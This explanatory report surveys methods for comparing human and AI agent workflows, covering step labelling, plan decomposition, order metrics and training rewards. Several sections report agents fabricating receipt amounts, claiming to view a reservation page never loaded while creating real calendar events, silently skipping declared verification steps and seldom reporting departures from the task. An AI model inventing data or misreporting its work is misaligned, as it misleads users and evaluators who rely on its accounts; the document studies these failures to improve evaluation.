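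The most serious labeling error is describing what the worker was supposed to do instead of what the worker did. For example, one step was labeled as extracting data from receipts when the agent had invented the data. A person comparing the labels would have counted that step as a match with the human workers, even though the agent's work was worthless.

Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to agents rarely reporting when they depart from the task. The researchers could not see any of the actions taken by two of the four agent systems, so they inferred them from the agents' written explanations and screenshots. Labels based on this material may partly reflect the agent's own account of its work.

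Their consistency check was too lenient to catch this reliably. Under its prompt, a step passes if the actions attempt to make progress towards the named goal, even if they fail, and a step with no recorded actions can pass too. Writing twelve invented amounts in a spreadsheet could easily pass as an attempt to extract the real ones.

MAP reduces the risk by withholding the task description from the labelling model, so the model cannot simply copy it. The label "edit amounts in spreadsheet" would be true whether the amounts were real or invented, so it would not reveal that they had been invented.

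A researcher has to check each step's label against the step's inputs and outputs. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reported seeing a reservation page without taking the snapshot needed to see it. The agent then created two real calendar events from the supposed booking. Anyone labelling from the agent's comments would have written "confirm reservation". The paper recommends judging a run by the state that the tools recorded and by the files or events it left behind.

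Software can do part of this checking. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of models that grade agents' trajectories, includes among its error types a tool input that appears neither in the task nor in the agent's earlier observations. If the agent enters 84.00 and no receipt it opened contains that figure, the entry needs an explanation. The total needs a separate check, because a correct sum may not appear on any receipt.

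*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) uses a simpler rule. It marks a run as fabricated if the step logs contain no tool output but the final answer includes a result that only a tool could have provided. This rule would catch an agent that never opened the folder, but not one that read a single receipt and invented the other eleven amounts.

It also helps to make the labelling model quote its evidence. In *HyWe* (2026), a project that generates and reviews web agents' trajectories, software searches the trajectory for every quotation a judging model gives and discards the judgement if one is missing. A genuine quotation may still not support the label, so a person should read a sample.

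For the receipts task, the checks could look like this:

| Label | What must have gone in | What must have come out |
|---|---|---|
| Read the receipts (R) | All twelve scans, in a form the model could read | Twelve amounts that match the scans |
| Type the amounts (T) | The amounts from R | The same amounts in the spreadsheet |
| Verify the total (V) | The finished spreadsheet and the amounts from R | A comparison or recalculation |
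| Mail the total (M) | The total from the saved file | A message in the accounts department's inbox |

If a step fails its check, the researcher should rename it to describe what happened, such as "enter invented amounts", rather than delete it. Human recordings need the same checks, because a person can also type a figure without reading the receipt.

### Choosing the level of detail

The right level depends on the question. Subgoals or methods work for comparing how two workers divide up a task, and functions or operations work for comparing how they use the software. Neither level is enough for studying reliability if it hides the few steps on which the result depends. A researcher should list those steps by hand before looking at the records, and keep them separate even when the analysis software would merge them. In the receipts task, those steps would include V and M.

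Fixing the level in advance also prevents researchers from choosing the one that gives the answer they prefer. Reporting at least two levels is better still, with the similarity between people shown for each.

Automatic labels can also change when the software is run again. Jiang and colleagues repeated their procedure three times on the same recordings, and the share of step descriptions that GPT-5.5 rated accurate varied with a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points. A difference of a few points between an agent and a person could therefore come from the labelling alone.

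Labelling by hand may be simplest for a small study. The MAP annotators needed about 25 minutes per record, so one person could label ten human recordings and ten agent runs of a short task in a little over eight hours. But the MAP records averaged only 78 actions. At the same pace, one of Wang and colleagues' 981-action recordings would take about five hours, so for work of that length it makes more sense to label automatically and have two people check a sample from each group.

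## Comparing how the task is divided into steps

Once both records consist of labelled steps, a researcher can compare how the human and the agent divided the task. Aghzal and colleagues did this for web tasks. The agents' steps came from plans they wrote before starting, but the same categories also apply to steps taken from a trajectory.

### Categories for comparing two lists

Aghzal and colleagues sort each human step into one of four categories:

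- **Perfect match:** exactly one agent step has the same intent.
- **Partial:** an agent step covers only some of the human step, such as "select an item" for "select the first item".
- **Decomposed:** the agent splits the human step into several smaller ones.
- **Missing:** no agent step corresponds to the human step.

They call an agent step **unmatched** if it has no counterpart in the human list. The table shows how all five categories apply to a possible agent plan for the receipts task.

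| Human step | Agent's plan | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Open the folder (O) | 1. Open the receipts folder | Perfect match |
| Read the receipts (R) | 2. Open each scan; 3. Note its amount | Decomposed |
| Type the amounts (T) | 4. Enter the amounts in the spreadsheet | Perfect match |
| Verify the total (V) | 5. Check that no row is empty | Partial |
| Save the spreadsheet (S) | None | Missing |
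| Mail the total (M) | 6. Mail the total to accounts | Perfect match |
| None | 7. Rename the scans by date | Unmatched |

Three of the six human steps (50%) have a perfect match, and one of the seven agent steps (14%) is unmatched. These percentages have different bases, so they can't be added.

The categories also don't show which differences matter. Splitting R in two is harmless here, and renaming the scans probably is too. The partial match at V is more serious, because checking for empty rows would not reveal that the agent had typed 84 for 48.

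### Splitting was commoner than omission

Aghzal and colleagues compared plans for the 104 test tasks in Mind2Web-Live, using the expert-based plans as the human reference. Their main agent ran on GPT-5 nano, a small model from 2025. It planned each task once in plain language and once in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, a formal notation that planning software can read. Every action in PDDL has preconditions, which must be true before it starts, and effects, which become true afterwards. The last step of the receipts task might look like this:

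```
(:action mail_total
  :precondition (and (total-verified) (spreadsheet-saved))
  :effect (total-mailed))
```

With this definition, planning software could reject any plan that mailed the total before verifying it. The agent in the study had less protection, because the model wrote its plan first and then wrote preconditions to fit it. The benefits of PDDL shown in the table may therefore come largely from its terse format.

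| | Plain language | PDDL |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of subgoals (human plans: 3.04) | 5.51 | 4.39 |
| Human steps with a perfect match | 60.6% | 67.7% |
| Human steps with a partial match | 5.7% | 7.4% |
| Human steps split into several | 29.5% | 22.7% |
| Human steps missing | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| Agent steps with no human counterpart | 29.4% | 15.4% |

In the plain-language plans, splitting a human step was seven times as common as omitting one. Two other small models also split more steps than they omitted. Claude Haiku 4.5 split 30.8% of the human steps and omitted 7.5%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash split 18.5% and omitted 11.6%.

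One task was to find the deals available at a particular amusement park. The human plan had two steps, going to the park's page and then to its ticket store. The plain-language agent plan had five steps, including a search of the ticket pages in case the site had no deals section and a final report on each deal and how to redeem it.

Some of these extra steps are sensible, but a reference built from key nodes rarely includes fallbacks or checks. In another task, one unmatched step was to confirm that a page had loaded, although a person might well have done the same.

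The agent's instructions can also affect how it divides a task. Aghzal and colleagues told the model to make each step "atomic", which probably encouraged it to split steps. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026), which compares plan formats for web agents, includes a planning prompt with an instruction to leave out verification steps. An agent given that prompt would be following instructions if it omitted V from its plan for the receipts task. A researcher should read the planning prompt before attributing a difference to the model itself.

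Aghzal and colleagues report that 68% of the splits in plain-language plans and 73% of those in PDDL plans turned a subgoal the agent could not carry out into steps it could. But splitting an already compact subgoal could make it harder. The risky splits assume details the agent has not yet seen, such as a particular button on a later page.

All these percentages depend on GPT-5 nano, which also assigned the categories. The researchers checked samples of its judgements about whether a subgoal or task had succeeded, but they report no check of the categories. Labelling errors probably don't account for the sevenfold difference between splitting and omission, but they could account for a difference of a few points between two models.

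Omissions may be rare, but a single one can ruin a task. *OS-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of long, repetitive desktop jobs, includes expense reports much like the receipts task. Some agents left out R, uploading a receipt without opening it to read it. They then had no source for the date and the amount, so they invented plausible ones, and every entry that depended on R was worthless. The paper suggests that agents have seen expense reports linked with uploading receipts more often in training than with opening them.

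### The substitution test

An agent's plan can differ from a human's without being the reason the agent failed. One way to test whether the plan was the cause is to give the agent the human plan, keep everything else the same, and run the task again. If the failure disappears, the agent's own plan was probably at fault. If the failure remains, the problem is more likely to be in execution, meaning the clicks, typing and reading needed to carry out each step.

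Both versions need several runs, because an agent that fails at random may succeed the next time whichever plan it has.

Aghzal and colleagues ran this test on all their tasks. With the human plans, GPT-5 nano completed every subgoal in 38.5% of the plans and succeeded at 36.4% of the tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded at 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 17.3%. Planning made some difference, since the human plans worked better than GPT-5 nano's plain-language plans, though its PDDL plans came close to the human plans. But GPT-5 nano still failed nearly two thirds of the tasks with a human plan, so execution seems to have been the main limit.

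Gemini's results suggest that an agent should not be judged by how human its plans look. Gemini was the least successful of the three models, even though its plans came closest to the human average of 3.04 subgoals. They averaged 3.63 subgoals in plain language and 3.19 in PDDL.

In the amusement park task, the agent failed at execution. Its PDDL plan was to open the deals section, select the park and extract the deals. It opened the menu of parks but failed three times to select the right one, so it never found the deals. Overall, 34.2% of GPT-5 nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and 32% of its attempts to go directly to a web address led to pages that did not exist. In another task, it had to filter jobs by the "Safety department" but instead clicked a button labelled "Safety", which led to a page about the company's safety practices.

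The success rates are weak evidence of how well current agents perform, because the models were small, dated from 2025, and worked from a text version of each page. The rates also depend on a language model's judgment of success, which the researchers agreed with in 43 of 50 cases.

A failure with the human plan could also mean that the plan was too brief for the agent, not that the agent executes badly. "Go to the ticket store" may be enough for a person who knows how such sites work, but an agent may need the step spelled out.

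The replanning results make this second explanation more credible. When a subgoal failed, the agent could revise its plan once, either continuing from the last successful step or starting again. The revised plain-language plans were less like the human ones. Perfect matches fell from 60.6% to 56.1%, and the share of agent steps without a human counterpart rose from 29.4% to 35.0%. In the PDDL plans, missing steps rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. Yet the agent completed more subgoals and tasks after replanning.

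Both parts of that result need some caution. The model was prompted to list only the remaining steps if it kept its original plan, which could explain many of the "missing" steps. Part of the improvement may also come from having a second attempt. Still, the revised plans drew on what the agent had learned about the site, which can make a plan better but less like a person's.

Wang and colleagues tried the substitution on two of the failures in their study. In the first, the agent had invented amounts for scanned bills. When given a human workflow as an example, it viewed the bills one by one, extracted the amounts and put them in a spreadsheet correctly. The agent could apparently read scans when it followed a suitable procedure, though an observer of the original run might have concluded that it could not.

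The second failure was in a data analysis task, where the agent got stuck navigating the folders and the human workflow did not help. Wang and colleagues then had a person find and collect the files, after which the agent completed the analysis correctly and 68.7% faster than a person working alone. The plan and the rest of the execution were therefore adequate, and the fault lay in finding the files. These were single demonstrations, not repeated trials, but having a person do one step is a useful follow-up whenever a human plan makes no difference.

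In the receipts task, a researcher could first give the agent the steps O-R-T-V-S-M. If the agent still mailed a wrong total, the researcher could supply the twelve correct amounts and run it again. A correct total would then suggest that the problem was in step R.

### Giving the agent a demonstration

A demonstration records a whole solution, so it contains more than a plan. A recording of the receipts task would also show which menu to open and where the total belongs. If an agent improves after seeing the demonstration, a researcher can't tell whether the order of the steps or these details helped.

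Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*, measured how large the effect can be. They used AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to do everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as those for email, payments and shopping. Showing the agent one trajectory from the most similar solved task raised its success rate by 29 percentage points, 16 more than a fixed, manually written example did.

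Selecting similar trajectories instead of using the fixed example also raised the researchers' measure of reliability across repeated runs by 20.8 points and their measure of robustness across variations of a task by 23.2 points. But language models had produced these trajectories, and software had checked that the solutions were correct. The benefit came from seeing a relevant solution, whether or not a person would have solved the task that way.

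The results of *SCUBA* (2025), a benchmark built on the business software Salesforce, are consistent with those of the substitution test. Giving agents demonstrations reduced their planning failures, which was the main reason their success rate rose. Their other main weakness was grounding, which means finding the right place on the screen to act.

The evidence from a game is weaker. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) describes people giving high-level plans to a trained agent in Crafter, where a player gathers materials and makes tools. With plans such as "craft an iron pickaxe to collect diamond", the agent got further than it did with its own planning and eventually mined the diamond that completes the game. But it took about 20 attempts, and the comparison used the best one, so the result doesn't show how reliable the agent was with human plans.

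The distinction between planning and execution still matters for more capable models. In *JustRUA*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that recorded freelancers, tested GPT-6 Astra as the controller of a simulated two-armed robot. The model used camera images to choose where each gripper should go, and ordinary software moved the arms. For each of 42 tasks, the team could give the model one expert-curated successful episode, either as 16 still images or as a written record of positions and commands.

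| | No demonstration | Images | Written record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 100 | 38.0 | 39.9 | 35.2 |
| Full successes | 31.0% | 35.8% | 29.0% |
| Objects passed between arms via the table | 9 | 15 | 13 |
| Objects dropped | 26 | 20 | 17 |
| Grippers closed on nothing | 47 | 50 | 53 |

The scores and success rates come from 111 episodes, and the counts of behaviour come from 42 of those. The demonstrations influenced how the robot worked, but Wang, Dang and colleagues conclude that neither kind of demonstration had a clear effect on the overall score.

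For example, in one task the robot had to flip a tile and add it to a row, which one arm could not do alone because of the angle required. Without a demonstration, the model never passed the tile to the other arm. With either kind of demonstration, it passed the tile by setting it down in the middle of the table. For the last step, the demonstration showed the tile gripped upright to push it into the row. The model did not copy this grip and knocked the row over, so it scored zero, the same score it would have received without passing the tile.

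It is debatable whether that final mistake belongs to planning or execution, since the demonstration showed the right grip. Execution is also harder with a robot arm than with a spreadsheet. But the same thing can happen in the receipts task, where an agent that has learned to verify the total may still mistype the address. So the researcher has to check the step that the demonstration was meant to change as well as the final result.

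### Declared and executed plans

Comparing plans is useful only if the agent's plan is related to its actions. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write a plan and then act one step at a time with the plan in view. A rule-based program checked whether the agent carried out all the declared steps in order, allowing extra actions in between.

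The agents often failed this check. They kept to the plan in 12 to 45% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark, on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation), Mind2Web and SWE-bench Verified (real programming problems). The paper's summary gives this range as 22 to 45%, which leaves out the lowest result. On WebArena, the agents kept to the plan in 42 to 68% of runs.

Longer plans fared worse, but a strict all-or-nothing check would produce some decline anyway. Suppose an agent carries out each declared step in its proper place with probability $r$, independently of the others. The chance that it keeps to a whole plan of $n$ steps is then

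$$r^n$$

On Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept to 39.2% of its plans of four or five steps, which implies an $r$ of about 0.81. With that value, the formula predicts about 26% for six or seven steps and 15% for eight to ten. The observed figures were 31.2% and 10.0%, so the agent's chance of departing from the plan at each step may have been about the same for long and short plans. On ALFWorld, however, Gemma-4-26B's rate fell from 49.6% for plans of four or five steps to 4.8% for six or seven, where the same calculation predicts about 36%. Those longer plans must have had some problem besides their length, perhaps because they belonged to harder tasks.

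People also found it hard to judge whether an agent had kept to its plan. On 100 ALFWorld runs, two human annotators agreed with each other only modestly (kappa 0.35), and the program agreed with them about as well (0.31 and 0.34), so the exact percentages are uncertain. Oota and colleagues also did not test people, so their results don't show that agents abandon plans more readily than people do.

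Abandoning a plan is not always a mistake. If the spreadsheet program saves automatically, an agent that planned to save the file and then skipped that step has adapted sensibly. But if it skipped a planned check of the total, anyone who relied on the plan would wrongly believe that the total had been checked. Which steps an agent drops therefore matters much more for judging its reliability than what share of its plans it follows.

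A plan's rated quality was also a poor predictor of success. A language model scored the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3, and the correlation between score and task success never exceeded 0.18. Most average scores were above 2.4, and a narrow range of scores tends to weaken a correlation. But the finding is consistent with the substitution test, where many failures occurred after planning.

Using software to enforce a plan helped more than only writing one. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek succeeded in 44% of tasks without a plan and 48% with a plan it could ignore. When the software broke the task into subgoals and assigned them one by one, success rose to 84%. On SWE-bench Verified, the rates were 38% without a plan, 36% with a plan it could ignore, and 44% with assigned subgoals. The paper's headline result for ALFWorld is 92%, but that method carries out several candidate plans and keeps the best attempt.

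Plans that the software does not enforce can still affect the outcome. *From Plan to Action* (2026) examined 21,120 runs of a programming agent with four models and eight variations of the plan it was told to follow. The agent solved more problems with the standard plan than with no plan. Without a plan, it fell back on routines from its training, which were often incomplete. Periodic reminders of the standard plan reduced departures from it and could improve success. But the agent did worse with a poor plan than with none. Researchers who substitute a human plan should check its quality first, because a poor one could make the agent look worse than it is.

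Reminders resemble a behavior in Wang and colleagues' recordings of people, who often went back to the instructions while working, particularly on long tasks. The agents did not do this. The researchers suggest that people may do it because they forget details, or to check that they understand the next step before starting it.

An average compliance rate can also hide how often agents follow a particular instruction. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compared 2,053 written instructions that software developers had left for coding agents with the changes the agents made. Mean compliance was 59.8%, but most instructions were either always followed or never followed. If the same holds for office work, an employer who adds "verify the total before mailing it" should test that instruction by itself, because an agent that follows most of its instructions may still ignore this one every time.

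### Planning everything first or one step at a time

Agents also differ in how far ahead they plan. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, call this the planning horizon. In step-by-step planning, the model chooses each action $a_t$ from the request $q$ and everything that has happened so far:

$$a_t \sim \pi(q, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model and each $o$ is the result of the action with the same number. In full planning, the model writes all the actions before it has seen any results:

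$$(a_1, \dots, a_T) \sim \pi(q)$$

Otani and colleagues let the full planner write a new plan if an action failed. Earlier comparisons had often left this out, which made full planning seem more fragile than it needs to be.

They tested both methods with four models on questions that required several look-ups in a database or in Wikipedia. Neither method was consistently more accurate. On one set of database questions, Gemini 3 Flash got 84.5% right with full planning and 69.1% step by step, partly because it tended to repeat failed searches when working step by step. On the Wikipedia questions, Qwen3 got 51.7% right with full planning and 61.5% step by step. Full planning typically used between a third and half as many tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, because the model did not have to reread the whole history before every action.

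When the researchers made the tools less forgiving of inexact requests, accuracy usually fell by similar amounts for both methods, so step-by-step planning showed no general advantage in handling unreliable tools.

These results apply to well-defined questions, and Otani and colleagues expect step-by-step planning to keep an advantage in exploratory work. Their agent also replans only when a tool returns no valid result, which is a weakness in a job like the receipts task. If it reads 48 as 84, the tool has returned a valid number, so the agent doesn't replan and the wrong amount goes into the total. Full planning is therefore safer for that task if the plan includes V as a separate step, with an instruction to return to the scans when the figures disagree.

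*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) gives another reason not to assume that acting step by step is better. In classic planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks or delivering parcels, agents that acted step by step succeeded less often than models that wrote out a complete plan, in every type of puzzle. The two groups used different prompts and software, so how far ahead they planned may not explain the whole gap. These puzzles also have fixed, known rules, whereas an office worker may find an unreadable receipt halfway through the folder. The number of steps was also a poor guide to difficulty. The delivery puzzles needed the longest plans, but models that planned in advance solved them as often as they solved the block puzzles.

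There is little evidence on which method people prefer for computer work. The closest comparison is *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), in which 146 people asked a chatbot for help with planning trips, meals or gifts, or with learning a new skill, and language models played users with similar requests. Except with gifts, the people were more likely to work towards a plan step by step, while the simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start.

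Both groups usually covered the whole subject broadly before going into detail, in 94% of the human conversations and 84% of the simulated ones. So people who proceeded step by step still tended to start from an overview. However, both groups were discussing plans with a chatbot and didn't have to carry them out on a computer. The result doesn't justify calling an agent unusual for planning the whole receipts task before opening the folder. The same caution applies to the full-plan web agent that Shahnovsky and Dror tested.

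## Comparing the order of steps

Two workers can divide a job into the same steps and still do them in a different order. For the receipts task, take the human order O-R-T-V-S-M as the reference and imagine three agents:

- **Agent X** does O-R-T-S-V-M. It saves the spreadsheet before verifying the total.
- **Agent Y** does O-R-T-S-M-V. It verifies the total only after mailing it.
- **Agent Z** does O-T-S-M. It never reads the receipts, so it has to invent the amounts, and it never verifies the total.

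X's order is harmless as long as it saves again if the check finds an error. Y's check comes too late to stop a wrong total from reaching the accounts department, and Z's total is worthless. A useful measure of order should distinguish X from the other two.

### Measures that compare whole sequences

The strictest measure is exact match, the share of runs whose sequence is identical to the reference. Gao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GRAFT*, use it to test models that plan chains of tool calls. For $N$ runs it is

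$$\text{EM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[a_i = h_i]$$

where $a_i$ is the agent's sequence in run $i$, $h_i$ is the reference, and the bracket counts 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are not. X, Y and Z all score 0.

Edit distance gives partial credit. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer sequence gives the normalised edit distance:

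$$\text{NED} = \frac{\text{EditDist}(a,h)}{\max(|a|,|h|)}$$

The similarity score is 1 minus the normalised distance, which is the number of edits divided by the length of the longer sequence. X needs two edits, one for each step it swapped. Y also needs two, because moving V from the end to after T takes a deletion and an insertion. Z needs two because R and V are missing. The longer sequence has six steps in each comparison, so all three agents have a normalised distance of 2/6 and a similarity of 0.667.

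Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues use Needleman–Wunsch alignment, which writes one sequence above the other and inserts gaps where that helps equal steps line up. A match earns one point, and a mismatch or a gap costs one. The best score for the first $i$ human steps and the first $j$ agent steps is

$$F(i,j)=\max\begin{cases}F(i-1,j-1)+s(h_i,a_j)\\F(i-1,j)-1\\F(i,j-1)-1\end{cases}$$

where $s$ is +1 if the two steps are the same and −1 if they differ. Software works through this formula from the start of both records and then traces back the alignment with the best total. For Agent Y the result is:

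```
Human:    O R T V S M -
Agent Y:  O R T - S M V
```

The similarity score is the share of positions that match, here five out of seven, or 0.714. X also scores 0.714, and Z scores 0.667. V appears as one omission and one addition because the alignment cannot show that Y moved a step.

People vary a good deal in the order of their steps by this measure. At the level of clicks and key presses, blind users agreed with each other even less than sighted users did, scoring 46.6 out of 100. They were more alike than sighted users in the short runs of steps they repeated, scoring 93.8, but they combined those runs in different ways.

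*GABench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that analyse networks of data, uses the longest common subsequence. This is the longest list of steps that appears in the same order in both records, even if other steps come in between. Dividing the length of this list by the length of the reference gives 0.833 for X and Y and 0.667 for Z.

Repeated steps can distort these scores much more than a swap does. Suppose a careful agent reads one receipt, types its amount, and goes on to the next, then verifies, saves and mails. It takes 28 steps, of which 22 have no match in the six-step reference. Its edit-distance similarity is 6/28, or 0.214, far below the score of the agent that invented everything. Under the *GABench* formula, the agent scores a perfect 1 because extra steps don't count against it. A researcher can avoid the problem by merging repeated readings and entries in both records in the same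 way before comparing them.

### Order preservation

Wang and colleagues separate the question of which steps two workers share from the question of order. They first match the steps and report the matched share of all steps in both workflows. Then they draw a line between each matched pair and count the steps whose lines don't cross. If $P$ is the set of matched pairs, and $(i,j)$ means that human step $i$ matches agent step $j$, a strict version of this count is

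$$\text{order preservation} = \frac{\left|\{(i,j)\in P : \text{no } (i',j')\in P \text{ has } (i-i')(j-j')<0\}\right|}{|P|}$$

The product is negative when two steps come in one order in the human record and in the opposite order in the agent's.

In X's run, the lines for V and S cross, so four of the six matched steps keep their order (67%). In Y's run, V crosses both S and M, which leaves three of six (50%). Z scores 100% because the four steps it carried out are in the human order and the measure ignores missing steps. Counting the pairs of steps that keep their order instead gives 93% for X, 87% for Y and 100% for Z, so Z, the worst agent, still ranks first.

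### Precedence constraints

A precedence constraint, written $a \prec b$, requires step $a$ to come before step $b$. A run satisfies it if every $b$ has the necessary $a$ somewhere before it. For a set of constraints $C$, the score is

$$\text{satisfaction} = \frac{\text{number of constraints in } C \text{ that the run satisfies}}{|C|}$$

Two constraints are enough to sort out the three agents: R before T, and V before M.

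| Measure | X (harmless) | Y (mails unchecked) | Z (invents amounts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit-distance similarity | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Needleman–Wunsch similarity | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.667 |
| Longest common subsequence | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.667 |
| Steps matched | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Order preservation | 67% | 50% | 100% |
| R before T | Yes | Yes | No |
| V before M | Yes | No | No |

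Small changes to the definition can change which plans pass. Z fails both constraints only because a missing step counts as a violation, and it would pass if the rule compared only the steps that are present. The first constraint also has to apply to each receipt separately. Otherwise, an agent could pass by reading one receipt before typing and inventing the other eleven amounts.

Satisfying the constraints doesn't make a run good, either, so an evaluation also needs to check the outcome. An agent that opens the folder and stops violates no constraints. Gao and colleagues report results for a planner called GNN4Plan, which could choose each next tool only from those that a dependency graph allowed after the previous one. Every transition it made was therefore legal, but its plans matched the correct sequence exactly in only 6 to 38% of cases, depending on the model and the set of tasks.

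### Human-like order and success

In the study by Wang and colleagues, 99.8% of the steps that human and agent workflows shared came in the same order, although the agents succeeded far less often than the humans. On average, 83.0% of steps matched. Agent Z's scores are almost the same, with 80% of steps matched and 100% of those in order. An agent can score this high and still produce worthless work.

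The 99.8% figure is also weak evidence that agents plan like people. It describes only top-level steps, and the task determines most of their order. For example, an agent or a person has to do an analysis before making slides about it. Because nearly every run scores close to 100%, the measure can't distinguish successful runs from failed ones.

In Shahnovsky and Dror's comparison, the agents differed more in how closely they followed the human steps, but this still had little connection with success. On the WebArena tasks, the agent that chose each action as it went carried out 82% of the human steps and had an overall success rate of 38.41%. The agent that wrote a full plan first carried out 58% of the steps and had a success rate of 36.29%. The difference in success amounts to about 17 of the 812 tasks, which could be chance.

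Both agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, at a setting that made its choices more random, so the success rates don't show how well current agents perform. The 82% and 58% figures also count human steps that the agent carried out at any point, so they measure shared steps more than order.

Shahnovsky and Dror's recovery rate does depend on order. They count a deviation when an agent's action doesn't fulfil the current human step, and a recovery when a later action fulfils one of the upcoming human steps. The step-by-step agent recovered from 36% of its deviations and the full-plan agent from 31%. These figures are close to the two agents' success rates, so Shahnovsky and Dror suggest that recovering and completing the task tend to go together. The averages can't establish this, because the runs that recovered may not be the ones that succeeded. The definition is also generous,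 since Agent Z would score a full recovery after skipping R because it goes on to later steps in the human record.

One of their examples shows why a human sequence can be a poor standard even when the agent's plan is wrong. The task was to find how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then to drive from Harvard to Boston's airport. The human switched the map to walking before requesting the first route. The full-plan agent's plan left this step out, so the agent would have noted the wrong duration for the walk. But the published human sequence never switches back to driving for the second route, so following it literally would give a walking time to the airport. Two constraints would reveal both omissions: the map must be set to walking before the first duration is read, and to driving before the second is read.

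### Training agents to match one sequence

Developers sometimes use similarity to a reference as a training signal. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, software gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded behaviour more likely. If the reward favours one valid order of steps over another, the model becomes more likely to use that order.

In *TIER*, Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with different rewards. One came from an earlier method, ToolRL, and depended on similarity to a reference sequence. Their own reward, TIER, uses no reference. Half of it depends on a correct answer, and the rest on a readable format, tool names and inputs that fit each tool's specification, and every call running without error. They then tested the models on tasks that needed chains of up to six calls to unfamiliar tools. The table gives the percentage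 of tasks answered correctly.

| Reward | 1 call | 2 calls | 3 calls | 4 calls | 5 calls | 6 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format and answer only | 94.4 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Similarity to one reference | 90.0 | 14.7 | 17.3 | 24.4 | 0 | 0 |
| TIER | 99.4 | 97.9 | 100 | 93.3 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| TIER without the check that calls run | 95.2 | 14.7 | 20.0 | 22.2 | 0 | 0 |

Kulkarni and colleagues attribute ToolRL's collapse to the growing number of valid routes in longer chains. A correct attempt earned a low reward if its route differed from the reference, so training pushed the model away from working solutions. The reward swung up and down during training, as we would expect if they are right.

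The last row of the table makes this explanation less certain. Without the check on whether calls run, TIER did about as badly as ToolRL, even though it still didn't penalise alternatives to a reference. Long chains evidently need a reward that tests whether the calls work, and ToolRL may have failed because it lacked one. The experiment doesn't separate the two causes, and it covers only one small model.

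Two further tests count against ToolRL, the reference-based reward. On the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of tool calls, the model scored 33.4% before this training, 39.1% after training with TIER and 0.4% after training with ToolRL. On NestFUL, where a model must reproduce the reference calls exactly, the TIER model scored 68.4% and the ToolRL model 47.6%, so the model rewarded for similarity to a reference matched the reference less often.

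A reference can still be useful as part of a reward. In *EnvFactory*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined a score for matching the reference calls with a score for reaching the right final state of the database. Accuracy on the same leaderboard peaked at 41.38% when the two scores counted equally, and was lower with either one alone. They point out that neither score is enough on its own, because independent look-ups can come in any order and the final state doesn't fully show how the agent reached it.

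That second limitation also applies to TIER. If Y's total happens to be right, all its calls run and its answer is correct, so it earns the full reward even though it mails first and checks afterwards. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes trial runs take few resources, can be repeated and are safe, and that real tools can have irreversible effects.

### Scoring partial orders

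A partial order specifies which steps must precede which and leaves the rest free. Researchers usually draw it as a dependency graph, with an arrow from each step to the steps that have to wait for it. A graph for the receipts task could be:

```
O → R → T → V → M
        T → S → M
```

Two orders of the six steps satisfy the graph, the human's and Agent X's. If the file doesn't have to be saved before the email goes out, the arrow from S to M can be removed, which allows a third order, O-R-T-V-M-S. The graph needs its other arrows, because with only "R before T" and "V before M", 180 of the 720 possible orders would pass, including some that verify the total before typing any amounts.

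*ToolSandbox* (2024) is an early benchmark that scores agents this way. Its designers specify milestones, such as a message having been sent, and link them in a graph. Software then looks for the best way of assigning the $m$ milestones to moments in the agent's run, using

$$\max_{f}\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\text{sim}(v_i, s_{f(i)})$$

where $v_i$ is a milestone, $s_{f(i)}$ is the recorded state assigned to it, and sim is how closely they agree, from 0 to 1. Only assignments that respect the arrows are allowed, but any order that respects them can earn full marks.

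Later benchmarks differ mainly in how much they check besides order. *M^3-Bench* (2025) ignores the order of calls that don't depend on each other. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) accepts any order that respects the dependencies, but a run passes only if it also meets eight other conditions, including an exact answer and no change to the data that the user didn't request. Agent X would pass such a test even if it switched between the two valid orders from one run to the next.

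*Prefix Executability* (2026) replays a run from the start and stops at the first action that couldn't properly be carried out, for instance because a required input doesn't exist yet. One of Gao and colleagues' measures instead counts the correct steps before the first mismatch with the reference. X gets three by that count, because its fourth step is S where the reference has V. X gets all six if we check only whether each step's preconditions hold. Y also gets six, unless someone has made verification a precondition for mailing.

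The way a requirement is written can change the score too. *SIGIL* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether an agent followed a procedure, and its rules count the right actions in a forbidden order as a failure. For the same mistake, Y fails one item if the procedure has the single requirement "verify before mailing", but two if "verify" and "mail" are separate requirements with the order attached to both. Percentages from differently written procedures are therefore not comparable.

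A simpler remedy is to score the agent against the closest of several human recordings. This works well for short tasks, but as tasks get longer, the number of valid orders soon exceeds the number of people it is practical to record.

### Who decides what must come first

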